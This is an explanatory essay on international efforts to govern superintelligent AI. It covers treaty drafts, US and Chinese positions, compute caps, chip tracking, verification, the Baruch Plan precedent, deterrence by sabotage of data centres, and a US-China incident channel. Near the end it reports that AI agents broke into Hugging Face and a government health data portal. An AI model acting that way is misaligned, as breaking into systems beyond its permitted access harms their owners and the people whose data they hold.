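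The American bills have a slightly better chance of passing than they did in September. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish report, described both countries' bills as unlikely to pass, partly because Republicans controlled Congress. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January. President Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

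Mynet adds that the British and American proposals would both oblige their governments to pursue a global treaty. This duty would be weak. Parliament can order ministers to negotiate, but it can't order China to agree, and a reluctant minister could comply by sending a few letters. In the United States the president conducts negotiations, so Congress would have little power to make an unwilling president seek a treaty. The domestic ban would have more effect, since it would apply to American companies whether or not other countries followed.

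Miotti supports both efforts but no longer asks for the international agency in the Miotti-Wasil draft. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he now proposes bilateral agreements and a coalition of powerful countries that would ban superintelligence at home and use their control over chips to stop everyone else from building it. He says this wouldn't require a global regulator. The plan could start with very few countries, but countries outside the coalition would face restrictions they had never accepted and have no international body to appeal to.

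### Existing institutions or a new one

Many scholars think governments are right to work with existing bodies. In 2024, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that no single institution could govern a technology with so many uses. They expected a "regime complex", a loose collection of overlapping bodies, each responsible for part of the problem. Aviation authorities could deal with AI in aircraft, for instance, while safety institutes tested general-purpose models.

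Huw Roberts and colleagues at Oxford and other universities reached a similar conclusion that year. They argued that governments would do better to strengthen existing bodies and coordinate them more closely, because rivalry between the major powers and the dysfunction of many international organisations would also obstruct any new central institution. Later events give this view some support. The safety institutes began sharing research within months of Seoul, while the UN institution is still only a proposal.

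Some lawyers add that existing law covers more than people assume. According to an essay on the legal website Just Security, most international rules are general enough to apply to new technology, and the International Court of Justice has confirmed that the law on the use of force applies to every kind of weapon. A government that sent AI agents to disable another country's hospitals would therefore break the law today. But no general rule forbids a government from training a model that could do so, and a compute limit is meant to prevent such models from being built. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) asks whether international law is the right tool for governing AI at all.

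The case for a new institution starts from this gap. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog compares AI to nuclear technology, which states judged too dangerous for national regulation alone when they founded the IAEA. It notes that China formally proposed an international AI institution in July 2025. Overlapping bodies can also leave some problems uncovered. The Council of Europe convention excludes defence and the UN panel excludes military AI, so neither would cover a dangerous model in an army's data centre.

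A middle course exists, but experience with computer attacks suggests how it could go wrong. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, recounts that a UN expert group on information security first met in 2004 and agreed on 11 norms of responsible behaviour in 2015. A forum open to all states followed in 2019, but the norms are still voluntary and attacks on critical infrastructure continue. If the AI panel and Dialogue took as long as the first group did, governments would have their first norms in 2036.

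The article therefore proposes keeping the UN's AI bodies but giving them deadlines in months and a few binding rules. Evaluators would test every model above an agreed compute threshold before release. Developers would announce large training runs in advance, report serious incidents to an international registry and prove that they could suspend a dangerous system. These changes would bring the existing bodies quite close to what the treaty letter called for, though without a ceiling on compute. States would still have to consent to the binding rules, so much of the difficulty of negotiating a treaty would remain.

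In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology executives' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Harold Hongju Koh, the US State Department's chief legal adviser from 2009 to 2013, has experience of what lawyers can do when governments are not making progress. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, a group that published statements on how international law protects hospitals, elections and infrastructure from computer attacks. According to Harvard Law School, more than 100 leading specialists signed each statement, and the group plans to take up AI as well.

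Similar statements on AI could appear within weeks, because they need no government's approval. Lawyers could, for example, set out what a state must do when it learns that AI agents on its territory are attacking computers abroad. They couldn't create a compute cap this way, since no existing rule contains one, but a clear account of states' existing duties would help governments decide which new duties a treaty should add.

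## Why rival states find it hard to agree

The United States and China stayed out of the 20-country statement of September 2026. Both governments say that humans must remain in control of AI, but they disagree about who should write the rules, and neither has offered to stop its own developers from building larger models.

### The American position

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance presented the Trump administration's view that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The United States then refused to sign the summit statement, which China signed.

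In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that aims for global technological dominance. The plan says that international bodies favour burdensome rules and that Chinese companies have too much influence on their standards. That September, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The same week, Trump promised the General Assembly an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons. So the administration can accept verification of other technologies, but it doesn't want an outside body to have authority over American AI.

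The United States objects even to international AI bodies that have no power. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI, which only writes reports, and the United States voted against. It is therefore unlikely to welcome inspectors.

The incidents of 2026 have changed the tone a little. In November Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In the same remarks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said that people had to watch it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. This is compatible with his opposition to globalist regulation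 if he means national rules that the two governments coordinate.

### The Chinese position

Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, twelve days before the treaty letter came out. It says every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. It supports testing based on risk, human control, a greater voice for developing countries and talks within the UN on an international institution. It also opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to American limits on chip sales.

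In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI action plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

China therefore sounds much closer to the treaty's supporters than the United States does. But neither the initiative nor the proposed organisation would limit the size of Chinese models or let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. China has so far given up nothing by supporting a UN institution. That support also conflicts with the MIRI draft, whose council would start with only two members. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. China would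 also have trouble explaining to its 28 partners why it had agreed to run AI jointly with Washington.

### One dialogue, two accounts

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this partly to their different aims. China saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans treated them as a matter of national security.

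Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to try again. Quartz (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state groups and thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about four months, on 20 September, when Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during a round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts this as the first dialogue.

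A few days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the leaders agreed on regular exchanges about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the exchanges the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both leaders agreed to use that term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) does not use it. Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, when asked about the difference, said only that it respected the American choice of words.

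The US administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including systems people use today, whereas the treaty drafts reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability. An American official who read a proposal to ban superintelligence might therefore think it would ban chatbots.

According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

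The next exchange was due by November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said that both governments had confirmed the formal dialogue for 27 November. If it took place, neither side seems to have publicised any result by the end of the month.

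The Shenzhen meeting produced one claim of an agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement contains this. China's account mentions AI's safety risks and human control but no military limits, according to the Czech report Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Since the Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, this one would not be a treaty under its rules.

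### The leader's losses and the follower's suspicions

The country with the best models expects to lose the most from a freeze. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The best argument for the leading country to negotiate now is that it will have less bargaining power once its lead shrinks. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. If Chinese developers are going to catch up, the United States could win more concessions for stopping now than later. This argument won't persuade anyone who expects the lead to grow, or who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will never need to negotiate again.

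China has the opposite worry. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that fairness between the two countries includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was pulling ahead. Anyone who believes this will see an American offer of a freeze as an attempt to stop China just before it wins.

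Whether a treaty keeps the trailing state behind depends on its terms. Suppose the leading state's largest training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the trailing state's used 10²⁶.

| Rule | What happens to the leader | What happens to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10²⁴, old models stay in use | Keeps its best model | Can't train a model to match it |
| Cap of 10²⁴, old models withdrawn | Gives up more | Starts again from the same level |
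| Cap of 5 × 10²⁶ | Can't train a larger model | May catch up |

The first rule is close to the MIRI draft, and a country that is behind in AI would like it least. The third would be easier for China to accept, but it would allow more of the large training runs that the drafters want to prevent, and the United States would have to accept losing its lead.

Past rivals have accepted unequal limits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan could have three tons of battleship for every five that the United States or Britain had. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union handled inequality better. It froze land-based long-range missile launchers at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet. The Americans accepted the smaller number because they had more bombers and were ahead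 in putting several warheads on one missile. A freeze on AI might work the same way if each country led in something the other valued, such as chips on one side and electricity or rare minerals on the other.

### One model, many uses

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in a 2023 study of dual-use technology that states find arms control hardest when outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian uses and when the technology has spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions worsen the conflict between inspection and secrecy. A battleship is useful only to a navy, but a model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help an army attack them, and the same weights may also translate contracts.

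AI has both properties, and armies are already using it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its opponents. He worries that commanders under pressure would come to rely on AI's recommendations. A general who believes the enemy will decide in seconds has a strong reason to oppose any limit on his own systems.

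Supporters of a treaty can reply that it should limit quantity and leave most uses alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets a country hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals it covers for purposes such as medicine and research. A compute cap would similarly let a hospital or an air force use any model below it. This argument holds only if small models are much less dangerous than large ones, and better algorithms are making that less true every year.

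### Expecting the other side to cheat

If each government expects the other to cheat, both may race even when both would rather stop, as in the earlier example with two states. Inspections could help, but they reveal secrets. The United States and China are far from solving this problem. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance with their new understanding. The rule is also so vague that it would be hard to tell whether a country had broken it.

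Verification doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze argued that it was good enough if it could reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. At the speeds assumed earlier, a hidden group of 800 H100s would take a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 2% of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. If both countries could keep their existing models, one such violation would probably not overturn the balance between them. A hidden group of 40,000 chips could match the compute of those largest runs in a year, but inspectors would be much more likely to find it.

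Nitze's standard is less reassuring if the violator also has a secret, much more efficient algorithm. A government that fears this will demand more intrusive inspections, and its rival will be more reluctant to allow them.

### Chips and export controls

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips in other countries. According to CNA, companies headquartered outside the United States now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

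A treaty that tracks chips would look dangerous to the Chinese government. China would have to tell foreign inspectors where its AI chips are and depend on factories in countries that cooperate with Washington, while the United States was already using the same supply chain to hold it back. The American government could use a register of chips to decide which data centres to cut off first. A Chinese official who argued that cooperation on safety was a cover for export controls could cite the events of that week as evidence.

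Export controls can also make chips harder to track. Bessent says Chinese buyers have placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can get with a licence, because China is developing its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect further controls to make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. If they are right, inspectors who traced chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea would miss a growing share of China's supply.

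The United States would lose its strongest bargaining tool if it gave up the controls. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Supporters of the controls can argue that China will not accept limits until it stops believing this.

The best answer is probably to trade chips for monitoring. Trump suggested on Fox News that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Under a treaty, China could buy them sooner if they went to data centres that inspectors could enter. China would get better chips, and the United States would know how some of them were used. However, China would have to trust that the supply would continue, and it has little reason to admit inspectors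 in exchange for chips it may soon make itself.

Economic pressure can also lead to restraint when both sides can hurt each other. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China answered in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, and the two sides then shelved both measures. That truce runs until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who says China needs to stop the spiral of export controls. Each side can end a trade truce in a day and see at once whether the other has ended it, but neither could tell so quickly whether the other had begun a secret training run.

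### Senators, companies and changing governments

Two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty signed by an American president, so 34 senators could block it. No party has held 67 of the 100 seats since the 1960s. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and one House Democrat, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But the House has no vote on treaties, and Senate Democrats would need many Republicans to join them.

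The US Senate can reach the two-thirds majority needed to approve a treaty when the danger is familiar and the president pushes hard. In 1963 it approved a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by 80 votes to 19. In 1999 it rejected a ban on all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48.

An agreement can avoid the two-thirds rule if Congress approves it by ordinary joint resolution, as it did with the 1972 missile freeze. A joint resolution needs only a majority in each chamber, although today's Senate usually needs 60 votes to end a debate. International law still treats such an agreement as a treaty. The president can also make some agreements alone, but American law requires Congress to approve any agreement that significantly limits the armed forces.

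AI companies and technology investors are spending money on elections to influence AI rules. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by technology investors and an OpenAI founder, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. A treaty might suit some companies better than national rules because it would also bind their foreign competitors, but none of them has much reason to welcome a low compute cap.

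No legislature would block a treaty that China's leaders wanted. Their difficulty is partly that they can't tell who speaks for Washington. Bessent publicly complained in November that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict certain chips. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that China sees an internal fight and doesn't know whom to talk to. She said a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. She also thinks Trump has had less room to keep his promises since the elections. Even if he keeps them, he has two years left in office, and the treaty MIRI drafted might have to last for decades.

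### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent is the American attempt in 1946 to place atomic energy under international control. As with AI, the technology had civilian uses, experts feared a race, and one country was ahead. The United States then had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to lead the negotiations, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. It would license and inspect less dangerous work and help countries use atomic energy peacefully. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

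Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered the same steps in reverse.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First | An authority takes over mines and plants and sends inspectors | States ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months |
| Later | The United States gives up its bombs | States work out a system of control |
| Who takes the risk in between | The Soviet Union | The United States |

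The American sequence would have opened Soviet mines, factories and laboratories to foreign inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. The inspections would also have revealed targets for an attack. Under the Soviet sequence, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs, their only advantage, before they could check whether anyone else was building one. Because the two governments distrusted each other, each had reason to propose its own plan and to find the other's unacceptable.

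The Soviet Union had objections beyond the order of the steps. It would not give up its veto in a UN where the United States could usually count on a majority, and it did not want a foreign authority to own part of its industry. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies were supplying the designs. In July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved a version of the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin might well have rejected any plan that left him without a bomb, whatever the order of its steps.

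An AI treaty would raise the same question of whether inspections or the freeze should come first. Starting with inspections would require China to reveal its data centres while American companies still had the best models, whereas American companies would have to stop before anyone could check that Chinese ones had stopped if the freeze came first.

Negotiators could reduce the risk of cheating by dividing the exchange into small, matched steps. Suppose a complete agreement is worth 40 to each side, but a side that takes what the other gives up and then cheats gains 100. If the whole exchange happens at once, each side gains more by cheating. Now suppose the agreement is divided into 20 steps, so that cheating at any step brings 5 and ends the deal, while each later step is worth 2. A side that cheats at the first step gains 5 but loses the 38 it would have received from later steps. At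 the eighteenth step only two more remain, so a cheater gains 5 and loses 4. Both sides can foresee this, so their trust might fail much earlier. The agreement would therefore be safer if it had no final step and its benefits, such as chip deliveries, continued as long as both sides complied.

### What a rival might prefer to a treaty

A government that fears AI could still decide against a treaty. The simplest alternative for the United States is to stay ahead of China. With a large enough lead, American companies could slow down when they found a problem without falling behind, and the United States would not need to trust China. But the lead helps only if the companies use the time for safety, which competition among them might discourage. The American government would also need to know how large the lead is. If it believed the country was twelve months ahead when the lead was really four,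 a six-month pause for safety tests would put China ahead.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, proposed deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain permanent dominance through AI, at first through spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Because each state knows this, none should dare to try. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" and believe it already exists. To make it more stable, they suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

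Deterrence needs no treaty, Senate vote or shared institution. But whereas a nuclear power threatens to respond after an unmistakable attack, a state trying to deter a rival's AI project would have to strike before any harm had occurred, based on intelligence about the rival's progress. Two governments could easily disagree about whether a training run was a bid for dominance or an ordinary product. The effects of sabotage are also temporary. If each attack delayed a project by three months, the attacker would have to succeed about every three months for as long as the rival kept trying. A project that needed few chips might escape notice altogether.

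The proposal also covers only part of the danger. It could discourage a country from racing to superintelligence, but it does little about a company that loses control of a model it considered harmless. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people. If a country could not control such a system, it could not use it to dominate anyone and would have less reason to build it. The threat of sabotage matters most for leaders who don't believe they would lose control.

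The two governments have instead chosen a narrow bilateral deal, an incident channel that resembles the hotline between Washington and Moscow more than an arms treaty. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

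Triolo points out that both governments would have to take two steps before even this modest arrangement could work. They would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. Otherwise an American official might learn from China about a dangerous agent. The governments would also have to decide how to protect sensitive details, because a useful warning might reveal a weakness in the defences of the country giving it.

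The United States and China could discuss testing next. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that they should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would fit Bessent's plan to compare testing methods. Wang Yi also said in October that the two countries should discuss globally applicable rules and standards, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). If both countries required similar tests, they would have the beginnings of a conditional treaty without having negotiated one. But a narrow deal could satisfy the public and remove the pressure for anything stronger.

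### What middle powers can do alone

Middle powers have more influence over chips than over models. Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies supply machines, materials, memory and finished chips that the leading developers can't easily replace. The United States has written a rule about Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because they have become important places to rent computing power. Any of these countries could require data centres on its territory to register their chips without US or Chinese approval, and the registers would provide part of the record a later treaty needs.

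They could also pay for research on verification, test the equipment in their own data centres or host the neutral site where inspectors would compare encrypted records. None of this would limit the leading companies, and even perfect inspections in a country that hosted 5% of the world's AI chips would reveal nothing about the other 95%.

Withholding supplies to force negotiations would be much riskier. If the Netherlands and its partners stopped selling chipmaking equipment to both powers until the two negotiated, this would hamper new chip factories, but the millions of AI chips already in use would keep working. Retaliation might also come quickly. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended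 the order giving it control within two months.

Middle powers have also written treaties without the great powers. Canada and Norway helped lead the negotiations for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty still made these weapons less acceptable, and many countries destroyed their stocks. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has done less because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A ban on superintelligence among countries that can't build it would be more like the nuclear treaty. It would be more useful if members also closed their markets to companies that ignored the ban.

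### What has brought rivals to agreement before

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers. They agreed on a hotline eight months later and signed the atmospheric test ban in August 1963. The treaty also depended on earlier negotiations, which had begun in 1958 and produced most of the text. The two sides still disagreed about how to verify a ban on underground tests. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They therefore left underground tests out of the treaty and banned those that each side could detect from abroad.

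The same approach could help with AI. Satellites could help to check a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁴, so rivals might agree on the higher cap first and leave smaller models for later. The drawback is that whatever an agreement leaves out can continue, as both countries' underground testing did for decades after 1963.

By 1972 two more conditions were in place. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in nuclear weapons, so neither side could hope to win the race, and satellites could count missile silos. Neither condition holds for the United States and China on AI. Each country can still hope to win, and outsiders can't see what a data centre is computing.

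The incidents of 2026 have had some effect, and a U.S. administration that had shown little interest in talks with China is now holding them. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report, attributes the revival of talks in May to alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's powerful Mythos model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that incident can't have started the dialogue, but it may have made the incident channel easier to agree on. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal.

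The incidents have not led either government to accept a limit. McGuire thinks that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear. Fewer than ten months have passed since July, and Trump and Xi are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December, so it is too early to conclude that the warning had no effect. But it differed from the warning of 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev each had to imagine losing his own cities. The worst known break-ins of 2026 involved American agents, the main victims were American companies and nobody died. A Chinese leader could regard them as proof that American companies are careless, and an American president could regard them as a problem for the companies to fix.
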